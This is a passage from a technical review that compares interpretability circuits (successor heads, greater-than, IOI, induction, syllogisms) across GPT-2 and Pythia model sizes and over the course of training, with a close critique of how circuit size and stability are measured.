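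Researchers found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Meta's Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The smallest and largest are probably Pythia models, since GPT-2 and Llama-2 don't come in those sizes. They found the first ones in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B.

Gould and colleagues studied head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B most closely. The head's input seems to encode an item's place in its series in the same way across different series. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the last digit of a numeral from the first MLP's output. The probe also gave the right place, modulo ten, for 94 of 102 tokens from the other series, such as 2 for "February". They report similar number features in other models, which suggests that a way of representing order recurs across models, as well as a type of head.

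A weight test shows what a head would write if it attended to "Monday", but not whether the model relies on that head. To test this, Gould and colleagues ablated head 12.0's direct contribution to the output on 128 passages from the Pile. The head was most useful where the next token continued a series, for example in numbered references. It also helped with acronyms, so "successor head" describes only part of what it does. There is evidence of successor heads across a very wide range of model sizes, but the best evidence of what they do in ordinary text comes from one model.

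Besides raising the successor's score, head 12.0 tends to score later items in the series higher than earlier ones. For an input of "fifth", for instance, it scores "eighth" higher than "second". A head like this would help a model with the next task, completing a date range.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues traced the greater-than task in GPT-2 small from the logits backwards. On "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the circuit works as follows:

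1. At the final "17", heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1 attend to "32" and write it into the residual stream.
2. MLP 8 processes this signal, mainly for the benefit of later MLPs.
3. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years above 32.
4. MLP 11 raises roughly the 50 years after 32, which in effect limits how long the war can last.

The evidence for these different roles comes from patching different routes out of each MLP. For MLP 8, patching the direct route to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching the routes through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. The corresponding drops were 28% and 32% for MLP 9, and 56% and 16% for MLP 10. MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it can only affect the logits directly.

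Hanna and colleagues found that only a few of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons matter much for the greater-than task. Adding up the contributions of the ten most important ones gives a rough version of greater-than. No single neuron performs the comparison, because the right pattern of years depends on the start year, while each neuron always promotes the same pattern and the input changes only how strongly.

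In the faithfulness test, the circuit gets the real prompt and the rest of the model gets an altered one. The probability difference is 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the full model. Swapping the two prompts lowers the difference to −36.6%. The circuit is therefore close to sufficient and clearly necessary.

The first step of the greater-than circuit looks like induction. The prompt contains "17", "32" and then "17" again, which is the pattern A B … A, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the IOI circuit. An induction head alone would predict "32", so the MLPs would have to turn that into a preference for larger numbers. If this reading is right, the first half of the circuit probably recurs in Pythia, given the results on induction. Those results don't cover the second half, where the comparison takes place.

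The circuit also works on some other prompts. It recovers 98.8% of performance on sentences about an event that "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY is any two digits, and 88.9% on price ranges. On lists of years in increasing order it recovers only 67.8%, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raises this to 90.3%.

GPT-2 small also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. When the prompt says an event "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model still predicts a later year. It also fails on "17YY is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have given the right answer but the model uses a different set of components. These prompts would make a good test for larger models because they could reveal differences that agreement on the original prompt would miss. A model that handles both directions correctly must either switch the circuit off when the wording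 calls for a smaller number or compare numbers in another way.

### Greater-than in larger models

Hanna and colleagues studied only GPT-2 small and left larger models to future work. Tigges and colleagues extracted greater-than circuits in Pythia, but the three measures they used to follow an algorithm from step to step are specific to IOI. Those measures would transfer poorly to greater-than because they track the roles of attention heads, and in greater-than the MLPs do the comparison.

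In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) make a direct but shallow comparison of greater-than circuits in six models, including GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. They introduce CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, and use EAP-IG to rank attention heads and MLPs.

| Greater-than circuit | GPT-2 small | Pythia-1.4B |
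| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance recovered in the patching test | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Performance recovered with all other components set to zero | 70.0% | 80.5% |
| Overlap between searches on different samples | 0.919 | 0.869 |

These overlap scores are weak evidence of a shared mechanism because the circuits are so large. At the setting Seth and colleagues used, the search keeps about 70% of the components, which would be roughly 109 of the 156 in GPT-2 small. The circuit that Hanna and colleagues found has 11. Even two random selections of 70% of the components would overlap by about 0.54.

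The choice of components matters, because random selections of the same size scored zero or below in both models while the chosen circuits scored above zero. But Seth and colleagues don't compare the heads and MLPs in one model with those in the other. The circuits also consist of whole components, and scoring circuits that way inflates larger models' results in the copying study. The claim that greater-than works the same way across sizes is still mostly a guess based on other tasks.

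Someone could test the guess in GPT-2 medium with fairly little work by patching the late MLPs one at a time, checking whether their outputs favour years above the start year, and then tracing which heads supply the start year. In Pythia, the search would have to allow for a longer route, because a head can't feed the MLP in its own layer.

### Retrieval tasks

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared more models but looked at whole layers instead of heads. They built 15 tasks in which a model has to find information in its prompt, such as the city in a short story. Some involve translation, computer code or repeated random patterns. They tested 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and analysed only model-task pairs with accuracy above 70%.

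Their main experiment moves a question from one prompt to another. Suppose the first prompt tells a story about Christopher in Valencia and asks for the city, while the second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the name. The researchers run the second prompt but replace the residual stream at the last token, in one layer, with its value from the first. There are three possible outcomes:

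- "Bob" means that the replacement came too early to matter.
- "Valencia" means that it came too late, after the model had already found the first answer.
- "Paris" means that the layer holds the question from the first prompt but not yet its answer, so later layers apply the question to the second story.

All three outcomes occur in Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers. Replacements before layer 13 leave the answer unchanged. Replacements at layers 15 and 16 produce "Paris" as reliably as the model normally answers questions, and those after layer 27 mostly produce "Valencia". The model therefore represents the question before it looks up the answer.

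Every model that could do this version of the task showed the same order, with the middle outcome between 40% and 80% of the way through the layers. When the researchers combined the question from one prompt with the text of another, 98 of the 106 model-task pairs kept at least 70% of the normal probability of the right answer. The effect appears in every model they studied, including GPT-2 small.

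The simplest task, repeated random patterns, is one of the exceptions. Its question is only the last few tokens, and the best layer for the replacement comes earlier than on the other tasks. In large models, the effect seems to be absent on this task. Variengien and Winsor suspect this is because these models are wider and the task is so simple, but they didn't test this.

They also used the method to protect models against misleading instructions hidden in the text. Replacing the residual stream with one from a single trusted prompt raised Pythia-410M's accuracy from 0% to 70.5% on one kind of misleading text. On another kind, it raised Pythia-12B's accuracy from 15.5% to 97.5%. The intervention works in both models, which differ about thirtyfold in size, but the layer has to be chosen for each model.

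The results are less regular for individual heads. In Pythia-2.8B, the heads that retrieve the answer vary with details of the prompt. Head 22.9, for example, contributes noticeably to naming the city only when the city is "Cusco", so whether a researcher includes it in the circuit would depend on which cities the stories use.

This can be true even though the copying study found no specialisation for common or rare words, because a head that responds to a single city would barely affect an average over hundreds of words. The two findings also concern different tasks and measure different things. Together they suggest that researchers should vary the content of their prompts before attributing a difference in heads to model size.

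### Syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced a reasoning task in GPT-2 medium and then looked for the same pattern at other sizes. The prompt is "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with random letters in place of A, B and C, and the right answer is C. They count an answer as correct if C scores higher than B. GPT-2 medium is right on 67% of the prompts, while random guessing between the two would be right on half.

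They describe the circuit as a form of error correction:

1. Heads in the early and middle layers repeat the first premise. Having read "all A are B", they promote B after the second "all A are".
2. At the second B, induction heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2 detect that B has occurred before.
3. At C, head 11.10 reads from the second B and writes a signal that lowers the score of B.
4. At the end of the prompt, heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 attend to C and bring forward the information stored there. Head 19.1 attends to B and A and suppresses them.

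Several of these heads also matter in the same model's IOI circuit. Heads 6.15 and 7.2 are induction heads on both tasks. Head 15.14 is a name mover on IOI and helps move the correct letter on this task. Head 14.14 was among the mover heads that Merullo and colleagues patched.

Head 19.1, which suppresses the repeated name on IOI, attends to the two letters that occur twice in the syllogism. It may therefore respond to repetition more than to a prediction that needs correcting. Copy suppression could explain its attention to B, which earlier heads have promoted, but is a less natural explanation of its attention to A. Kim and colleagues didn't test these alternatives.

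Disabling the circuit lowers performance, and keeping only its heads restores it, both when the syllogisms use letters and when they use true premises such as "All men are humans". With false premises, such as "All people are blond", the circuit is still necessary but no longer sufficient, apparently because other heads that carry knowledge about the world interfere. Kim and colleagues also tested 15 valid forms of syllogism. The circuit is necessary and sufficient for the four on which GPT-2 medium reaches at least 60% accuracy, and for one of the others.

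The researchers report similar patterns of suppression and information flow across GPT-2 sizes, but GPT-2 small does poorly on the task and one of its patching patterns is reversed. In the larger models, individual heads contribute in more complex ways. As an after-the-fact explanation, they suggest that world knowledge interferes more as models grow. GPT-2 XL's scores fit this, since it does worse on letters and better on real words.

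In Pythia, the pattern depends on size in a similar way:

| Model | Accuracy with letters | Accuracy with true premises | Accuracy with false premises | Patching pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 19% | 2% | 2% | Erratic |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 12% | 21% | Erratic |
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% | Compatible with GPT-2 medium |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | 31% | 43% | Compatible with GPT-2 medium |

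The two smallest models can't do the task, so the circuit's absence in them is not evidence against a shared mechanism. Pythia-1B's internal pattern resembles that of GPT-2 medium, yet it ranks the wrong letter higher 70% of the time. The suppression signal may be present but too weak to overcome the early pull towards B. If so, a patching pattern can recur in a larger model without producing the same behaviour, and a comparison of circuits has to measure how strong each step is as well as whether it is present.

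## When circuits form and how their heads change during training

Circuits in different models can also match in when they form, but comparing finished models can't reveal this. It also can't reveal whether the heads that first fill a role keep it until the end of training. Researchers can study both questions in Pythia but not in GPT-2, which has no public training checkpoints.

### When roles and abilities appear

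In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, Tigges and colleagues tested the heads in each model's circuit for known roles at every checkpoint and tracked the total score for each role over training.

| What appears | Tokens seen by then |
| --- | --- |
| Induction heads | Soon after 2 billion in most models |
| Successor heads | About the same |
| Greater-than performance | Immediately after the induction heads |
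| Name mover heads | 2 to 8 billion |
| Copy-suppression heads | Similar to name movers, but at varying speeds |
| IOI performance | Together with the name movers or just after |

All of this happens in the first 3% of training. Pythia's checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart in this range, so "the same time" means within a few checkpoints.

The close match between roles and performance is partly a result of the method. Tigges and colleagues scored only heads that belonged to the circuit, and they note that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model can't yet do the task, are generally not meaningful. They could therefore have missed a head that copied names long before the model could solve IOI. Trott avoided this problem by testing every head for previous-token behavior, and found that previous-token heads begin to appear at 1 to 4 billion tokens.

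Larger models don't always learn faster. All models above 160M learn greater-than at about the same rate. The same is true above 70M for a pronoun task, in which the model should complete "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he". On IOI, the models from 410M to 2.8B learn fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learn more slowly, at about the pace of Pythia-160M. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there is a limit to how fast the necessary heads can form, and therefore to how fast even a large model can learn the task. But they didn't search for circuits in the 6.9B and 12B models, so they can't say whether name movers form late in them. The learning rate also differs between sizes and could be why these models learn IOI more slowly.

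Work on other tasks finds similar timing. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. The models were tested on pairs of prompts such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and got a pair right only if they preferred "is" after the first and "are" after the second. Up to step 512, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right because it preferred the singular. By step 2,000, or 4.2 billion tokens, Pythia-1B got 99.0% right, which is within the Pythia-410M seeds' range of 88.5% to 100%.

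Models of different sizes are more alike at the start of learning than at the end. Rivière and Trott tested nine Pythia sizes from 14M to 12B on ambiguous words. They measured how well the distance between a word's internal vectors in two sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. The predictions improved sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000, when attention to the disambiguating word also rose in all nine seeds of Pythia-14M. By step 2,000, Pythia-14M had almost reached its final level, where the distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings. Larger models kept improving, with Pythia-410M reaching 52% and Pythia-6.9B reaching 60%. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks so simple that nearly all the models finish at the same level, which would hide such a difference.

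The similar timing within Pythia doesn't extend to all models of similar size. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia-1B with OLMo-1B. Pythia-1B already had a strongly selective induction head at step 1,000, after 2.1 billion tokens, and at least five by about 6 billion. OLMo-1B had fewer than three at 10 billion tokens and reached three by 23 billion. This suggests that the 2 to 8 billion token range is specific to Pythia, but the comparison doesn't identify the cause because the models differ in training data and in other ways.

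### The quantization model

Tigges and colleagues see the shared timing as evidence for the quantization model of neural scaling, which Eric Michaud and others proposed. In this model, a network learns separate skills, starting with those needed most often in the training data. The Pythia models train on the same data in the same order, so by any given step they have all seen equally many examples that require a particular skill, and they should learn the common skills at about the same time.

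Shared timing is weak evidence for the quantization model, because any theory in which a skill takes a certain number of examples to learn would also predict it. The quantization model's more distinctive prediction is that more common skills form before rarer ones. Tigges and colleagues couldn't test this because they didn't measure how often text in the Pile requires copying a name or continuing a series. Finding that rarer skills regularly form first, or that the order changes with model size on the same data, would count against the quantization model.

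Another test would be to remove many of the passages that call for one skill and retrain the model. If the quantization model is right, the skill should then appear later. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that changes to the training data strengthened or weakened the induction heads of a 14M-parameter model by varying amounts. That result is about the strength of the heads, so it doesn't test the quantization model's claim about the order in which skills appear.

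Two existing results fit poorly with the idea that frequency in the training data sets when circuits form. When the 6.9B and 12B models fell behind the mid-sized models, they had seen as many IOI-like passages, so frequency can't be the only factor. Many skills also appear within a few checkpoints of one another, including induction, continuing a series, agreement and telling word senses apart. It would be surprising if all of them were needed about equally often in the Pile. A shared prerequisite might explain the cluster better. For example, the IOI circuit needs induction heads, so induction would form before IOI whatever the frequencies.

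### Changing roles in Pythia-160M

Individual heads can lose their roles after a circuit has formed. Tigges and colleagues followed up to five heads for each role in Pythia-160M. Head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost its role towards the end, just as head 11.0 became a stronger successor head. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same, as did the shares of influence that measure the three IOI steps. Earlier studies found that heads kept their roles once they had them, but those studies used small models trained on no more than 50 million tokens, which may be too few for such changes to appear.

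Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may be part of the cause, but they leave the exact mechanism to future work. Self-repair usually means that later parts of a trained model compensate when an earlier part fails, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. In that case, the weights stay fixed and only the inputs to the later parts change.

Self-repair can't fully explain the rise of head 11.0. The successor test uses only the model's weights, so a higher score means that some of those weights changed. Self-repair could still have helped, because if other heads immediately compensate for the decline of head 5.9, the model's predictions hardly get worse and training does little to restore 5.9's weights. To test this, researchers could disable 5.9 at a checkpoint shortly before its decline and see whether 11.0 contributes more.

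It's also uncertain whether head 11.0 took over from head 5.9, since the successor score doesn't measure how much the model relies on a head. The evidence for a handover is that the two changes coincide in one training run.

### Handovers in other Pythia models

Yao and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a handover, because they intervened on the heads at each checkpoint. In one test, they replaced a head's output with its average. In the other, they replaced it with the head's output on the sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number. Early in the training of Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried almost all the information about the subject's number to the position before the verb. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important. It remained so until the end of training, when it accounted for about two-thirds of the effect in both tests. Head 15.2 remained a weaker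 second route. None of the 11 models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

The neurons that supplied the information changed less than the heads that carried it. Yao and colleagues counted how many MLP neurons at the subject they needed to account for half of the effect:

| Model | Step 2,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 143,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 21 | 31 |
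| Pythia-410M, eight typical seeds | 345–766 | 14–178 | 6–58 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 3 | 491 | 14 | 30 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 4 | 446 | 160 | 255 |

Of the 21 neurons in Pythia-1B's set at step 18,000, 18 were still there at the end of training. Over training, the leading neurons gradually switched from the route through head 15.7 to the one through head 13.7. The exact counts depend on the threshold, and with a threshold of 70% of the effect, the count for Pythia-1B rises again at the last checkpoint. But the large early drop in the count occurs in every typical seed, while performance stays fairly stable.

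Seeds 3 and 4 are unusual because their training had loss spikes, which are sudden rises in prediction error. In seed 3, the spike did not set back the model's performance on agreement, even though none of the 12 neurons that mattered at step 50,000 were among the 30 that mattered at the end. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to do agreement and had to relearn it.

A head that loses one role may still matter to the task. In Pythia-1B, Xu found three early induction heads that later became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token. Ablating all three lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed. At the end of training, ablating them didn't lower accuracy, while ablating the final induction heads lowered it by 3.8 points. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads became duplicate-token heads, but ablating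 one of them still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points at the end of training, more than ablating random heads from the same layer did. Head 4.6 in Pythia-160M may therefore have kept contributing to IOI even though it failed the name-mover test.

Something like a handover also occurs in Pythia-14M, between two third-layer heads that attend to the disambiguating word. Ablating one hurt performance more early in training, and ablating the other hurt it more later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". In Pythia-410M, they ablated six heads and measured performance from the final layers. Step 1,000 was the only point at which this did more damage than ablating control heads. The model may have developed alternative routes after that, although they didn't trace any.

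### Measuring the drift with Jaccard similarity

To follow a whole circuit over time, researchers compare its members at different checkpoints. Jaccard similarity is the same ratio as the overlap in the copying study, members shared divided by members in either set:

`J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|`

Jaccard similarity is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. In Xu's figures for induction in Pythia-1B, five heads passed the test when the circuit formed and three passed at the end of training. Two heads were in both groups and six were in at least one, so the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. The number of induction heads fell only from five to three, but three heads left and one joined.

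Tigges and colleagues computed this similarity for the attention heads and MLPs in their circuits, from Pythia-70M to 2.8B. Similarity to the final circuit rises over training but fluctuates throughout as components enter and leave. It rises more smoothly when they compare edges weighted by importance, which suggests that much of the fluctuation comes from components that matter little. They also compared each circuit with earlier ones and found that larger models generally have higher similarity and fewer abrupt drops. The circuits in Pythia-70M and 160M are the most volatile.

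Circuits generally stabilize during training, but the pronoun task's circuit can change significantly even late in training. This task relies mostly on MLPs, and Tigges and colleagues didn't assign roles to its components as they did for IOI. The late changes could mean that one component replaced another with the same function, or that the model began to solve the task differently.

### Are larger circuits really steadier?

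Circuits in larger models also tend to have more components, which alone affects the similarity score. Replacing one component of a 10-component circuit leaves 9 in common out of 11, a score of 0.82, while replacing one in a 100-component circuit leaves 99 out of 101, or 0.98. A switch like the one from head 5.9 to head 11.0 would therefore lower the score much less in a large circuit.

However, the number of components doesn't affect the typical score if the same proportion is replaced. Replacing 10 out of 100 gives 90/110, which is also 0.82. But the score varies less around that value when there are more components. Suppose each component has a 10% chance of being replaced between two checkpoints, independently of the others. A 10-component circuit will often lose none or two, so its score will jump between 1.0 and 0.67. A 100-component circuit will usually lose between 7 and 13, so its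 score will stay between 0.87 and 0.77. The number of components could therefore explain why larger models show fewer abrupt drops. For it to explain their higher average score as well, larger models would have to replace a smaller proportion of their components.

The search is also noisy. Tigges and colleagues don't report how similar two circuits would be if they searched the same checkpoint twice with different prompts. In the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, repeated searches of the same finished model generally agreed less when the model was larger. That study compared edges and used a different search method, so its figures don't apply directly here, but it shows that similarity can be well below 1 even when the model hasn't changed.

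Other evidence doesn't clearly support the idea that larger models are steadier. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that induction heads in a 14M model kept their function throughout training, and takes this as a sign that circuits in small models are relatively rigid. Pythia-1B, which is about 70 times as large, replaced most of its early induction heads. These results may be compatible with those of Tigges and colleagues, since a head whose importance is close to the cut-off can move in and out of a circuit while keeping its role. Repeating the circuit search several times at each checkpoint would show how much of the volatility in the small models comes from such heads.

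## Whether larger models use more heads for the same role

Circuits in larger Pythia models tend to contain more components than circuits in smaller ones, possibly because larger models spread a role such as name mover over more heads. But the count of components also depends on what researchers include, where they set their thresholds and how many heads the model has in total.

### Three meanings of circuit size

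Researchers use "circuit size" for at least three quantities:

- The sufficient count is the fewest components that can do the task when everything else is ablated.
- The removal count is the fewest components whose ablation breaks the task.
- The role count is the number of heads that pass a test for a role, such as copying names.

These can differ even within one model. Suppose that seven heads can write the right name to the output, and that together they produce a logit difference of 4.0 (the numbers are invented):

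| Head | Contribution | Passes the copying test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | Yes |
| B | 1.0 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | Yes |
| D | 0.3 | No |
| E | 0.2 | Yes |
| F | 0, or 1.0 if A is ablated | Yes |
| G | 0 | Yes |

The sufficient count is three if a circuit has to reach 80% of the full difference, or 3.2, because heads A, B and C give 3.5 and no two heads reach 3.2. The removal count is four if breaking the task means losing 80% of the difference. Ablating A, B and C still leaves 1.5 because F replaces part of A's contribution, so F must be ablated too. The role count is six.

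Without the backup from F, removing three heads would be enough to break the task. When contributions simply add up and none is negative, keeping a set of heads that carries 80% of the total is enough to preserve the task, and removing that same set is enough to break it. The number of removals needed also depends on the threshold. If breaking the task means losing only half of the difference, two removals are enough even with F's backup.

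Most circuits also have several steps. Suppose that all these heads contribute nothing without one particular S-inhibition head. The sufficient count then rises from three to four, because the circuit needs the extra head, but the removal count falls from four to one. A model's circuit can therefore be larger by one measure and smaller by the other.

The number of name movers in GPT-2 small depends on how closely a head must resemble the original three. When those three are ablated, eight backup heads almost fully replace them. Wang and colleagues found that, before any ablation, four of the backup heads closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy them, and two mainly copy the repeated name. Including only the four close matches brings the total to seven, and including all eight brings it to eleven.

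### Circuit size and model size in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that circuits grow with the model. They searched for the smallest set of edges sufficient to recover 80% of the model's performance. They then counted the heads and MLPs in each circuit, averaged the counts over all checkpoints and correlated the averages with model size.

They don't state how many models went into each correlation. The circuits cover Pythia-70M to Pythia-2.8B, a range with six models, but Pythia-1B seems to be missing from the study, so there are probably five. The 154 checkpoints don't add data points, because each model contributes one average per task. With so few points, even unrelated quantities can correlate strongly:

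| Task | Correlation | Probability by chance, 5 models | Probability by chance, 6 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 0.72 | 17% | 11% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.72 | 17% | 11% |
| Greater-than | 0.9 | 4% | 1% |
| Pronouns | 0.6 | 28% | 21% |

The last two columns give the probability of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if circuit size and model size were unrelated. These probabilities are rough because the standard calculation assumes normally distributed values, and the parameter counts are very skewed. Only the correlation for greater-than is significant at the usual 5% level. All four correlations are positive, which is some further evidence that circuit size grows with model size, but they come from the same few models, so one model with unusually large circuits could raise all four.

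Even if the relationship is real, it may not come from the number of heads, because the counts also include MLPs. A Pythia model has one MLP per layer, from 6 in Pythia-70M to 32 in Pythia-2.8B. Across the five models, the number of parameters has a correlation of 0.84 with the number of MLPs and 0.95 with the total number of heads. Randomly picking a fixed proportion of each model's components would therefore produce a correlation of about 0.95, higher than any of the four in the table.

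The limits of the search might also have strengthened the correlation. The search started with a range of one edge to 5% of the model's edges. If we count edges as Hanna and colleagues did for GPT-2 small, and allow for Pythia's parallel layers, 5% is about 180 edges in Pythia-70M and about 80,000 in Pythia-2.8B. If Pythia-70M needed more than 180 edges for a task, the limit could have kept its circuit too small. This is plausible because circuits in the copying study kept 31% of the edges in Pythia-70M and 3% in Pythia-1.4B, but that study used a different search. Tigges and colleagues don't report how often a search reached the limit.

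Pythia-70M is a doubtful data point for IOI. It has the smallest IOI circuits, but it never learns the task, so its circuits recover 80% of a performance that is already very low. Excluding it would reduce the sample to four models, and a correlation would then have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

In their appendix, Tigges and colleagues conclude that a larger model "needs more heads of the same kind" and that roles become more diffuse with size. They infer this from the total number of components and don't report separate counts for name movers, S-inhibition heads or any other role. They scored the heads for each role, but they rescaled the summed scores over training, so the published curves show when a role develops, not how many heads share it. The conclusion may be right, but testing it requires counting the heads in each role.

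### Counting roles in GPT-2 small and medium

The published IOI circuits make such a count possible for two GPT-2 models.

| Role | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name mover | 3 | At least 5 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 3 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 1 |
| Induction | 4 | At least 3 |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | No full list |
| Previous-token | 2 | Not tested |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Not tested |

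GPT-2 medium has more name movers than GPT-2 small, but not more S-inhibition heads or negative name movers. It has 2.7 times as many heads overall, so if each role kept its share, we would expect it to have about eight name movers, eleven S-inhibition heads and five negative name movers.

For name movers, that expectation may be close to right. Merullo and colleagues list five and add "among others". Elsewhere in the paper, they treat 14.14 as an IOI mover and mention three more (16.2, 20.6 and 20.12) that IOI shares with a task about capital cities, which brings the total to nine. But if GPT-2 small's count includes the four backup heads that closely resemble name movers, the increase is only from seven to nine.

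The two groups also used different cut-offs. Wang and colleagues picked out the heads with clearly large effects and then tested what those heads did. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads in each round of patching. This largely fixes the number of heads in advance, because 2% is about three heads in GPT-2 small and eight in GPT-2 medium, regardless of how many each model uses. They may not have applied the rule exactly as described. Three rounds of eight heads give at most 24, but their reported overlap between IOI and Colored Objects implies 29 heads for IOI.

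The S-inhibition count is harder to dismiss because the rule would have admitted about eight heads, and only three of them had this role. The drop in negative name movers is less trustworthy, because the count stays at two if one replaces head 19.1 with the two heads that McDougall and colleagues found.

Merullo and colleagues also traced the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 medium, using 200 prompts. As in GPT-2 small, induction heads attend from the final "17" to the last two digits of the start year, and late MLPs do most of the numerical comparison. These similarities are better evidence than CircuitKIT's overlap scores that the greater-than algorithm recurs, although they don't establish which years each MLP promotes.

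The greater-than circuit has 7 heads and 4 MLPs in GPT-2 small, and 9 heads and 9 MLPs in GPT-2 medium, so most of the growth is in MLPs. The circuit uses a similar share of each model's MLPs (33% and 38%), but its share of the heads falls from 4.9% to 2.3%. The cut-offs differ here too, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But if greater-than circuits grow in the same way in Pythia, the high correlation between their size and model size needn't mean that any role has gained many heads.

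### Two conflicting counts for induction

Two papers from 2026 report very different numbers of heads for induction in Pythia. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu finds circuits of 3 to 11 heads in models from 124 million to about 1 billion active parameters, and concludes that circuit size grows more slowly than the total number of heads. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh had to remove 22 heads to break induction in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, and concludes that the circuit is more distributed in larger models.

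| | Xu | Venkatesh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 2,000 random sequences with one repeated pair of tokens | 200 random sequences with one repeated pair of tokens |
| Performance measure | How often the right token ranks first | How far the model's loss is below chance |
| Heads removed | All heads above a selectivity threshold, together | One more head at a time |
| End point | Accuracy at or near zero | 80% damage |
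| Pythia results | 11 heads in 410M, 3 in 1B | 22 heads in 1.4B, 28 in 6.9B |

The two studies share no Pythia size above 160M, so some of the difference could be real, but their definitions differ enough to explain much of it. Xu uses the role test from the IOI work to select heads, at a threshold of 50 times uniform attention, then confirms by ablation that the task depends on them as a group, whereas Venkatesh estimates a removal count.

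The number of heads counted in the circuit depends heavily on the selectivity threshold. In Pythia-1B, Xu ablated the three heads above the usual threshold, and accuracy fell from 4.05% to 0.25%. Lowering the threshold to 30 added three heads, and ablating all six reduced accuracy to 0.05%. At a threshold of 10, there were eleven heads, and ablating them reduced accuracy to zero. The circuit has three, six or eleven heads, depending on whether the ablation has to remove 94%, 99% or all of the effect. In Pythia-410M, ablating eight heads removed 97% of the effect, and ablating eleven removed all of it.

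The performance measures probably account for more of the gap. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right token. In Pythia-1.4B, it is 5.8 below the chance level. If damage means the share of this advantage removed, 80% damage requires raising the loss by 4.7, which divides the typical probability of the right token by more than 100.

Accuracy could reach zero after far fewer removals than it takes to eliminate 80% of the loss advantage. Before any ablation, Pythia-1B ranks the right token first on only 81 of the 2,000 prompts. A fairly small loss of signal could push the token out of first place on nearly all 81, even if its probability stayed far above chance.

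The order of removal may also inflate the higher counts. Venkatesh appears to have ranked the heads once, partly by where they attend, and then removed them in that order. Some of the 22 heads may attend to the right position but contribute nothing. In the invented model with heads A to G, removing heads in order of their individual contributions would take six or seven removals to do 80% damage, although removing the right four is enough. Backup head F would come near the end of the list because it contributes nothing until A is removed. The figures of 22 and 28 are therefore safer to treat as upper limits on the removal count.

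The type of ablation explains little of the gap in Pythia. Xu sets a head's output to zero, and Venkatesh seems to zero its values, which has the same effect when every head has its own values.

This equivalence does not hold in the Qwen2.5 models, which Venkatesh compares with Pythia. In Qwen2.5, six or seven heads share one set of values, so a removal that zeroes the shared values disables all of those heads at once. Qwen2.5 needs fewer removals than Pythia, only two to six for induction and one for IOI, but some of this difference may come from counting a group of heads as one. Venkatesh argues that attention design matters more than size, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and methods.

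### Does Pythia-160M have working induction heads?

Venkatesh reports no measurable induction circuit in Pythia-160M. On the repeated-pair prompts, the model's loss is 7.7 above the chance level, and removing up to 20 heads does no meaningful damage. If chance means guessing evenly over the vocabulary, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in 100 million.

Other results contradict the claim that Pythia-160M has no induction circuit. In the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the model correctly copied at least 92.9% of the targets after a repeated five-token prefix. Xu used a single repeated pair, much as Venkatesh did, and found that the model ranked the right token first on 4.7% of the prompts. That is low, but random guessing among the roughly 10,000 tokens in the test would be right only about 0.01% of the time. Ablating two heads, 8.2 and 5.0,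 lowered accuracy to 0.05%. In Venkatesh's own results, the best head scored 0.672, which appears to be the average share of its attention on the right position.

Average loss and accuracy can disagree this much because extreme errors can dominate an average loss. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 50% on one prompt in twenty and a probability of one in a billion on the rest. Its average loss would be about 20, compared with about 11 for giving every token equal probability, even though it does induction well on some prompts. A loss as high as the one in Pythia-160M could also come from an error in the experiment, and measuring accuracy on the same prompts would help distinguish the two explanations.

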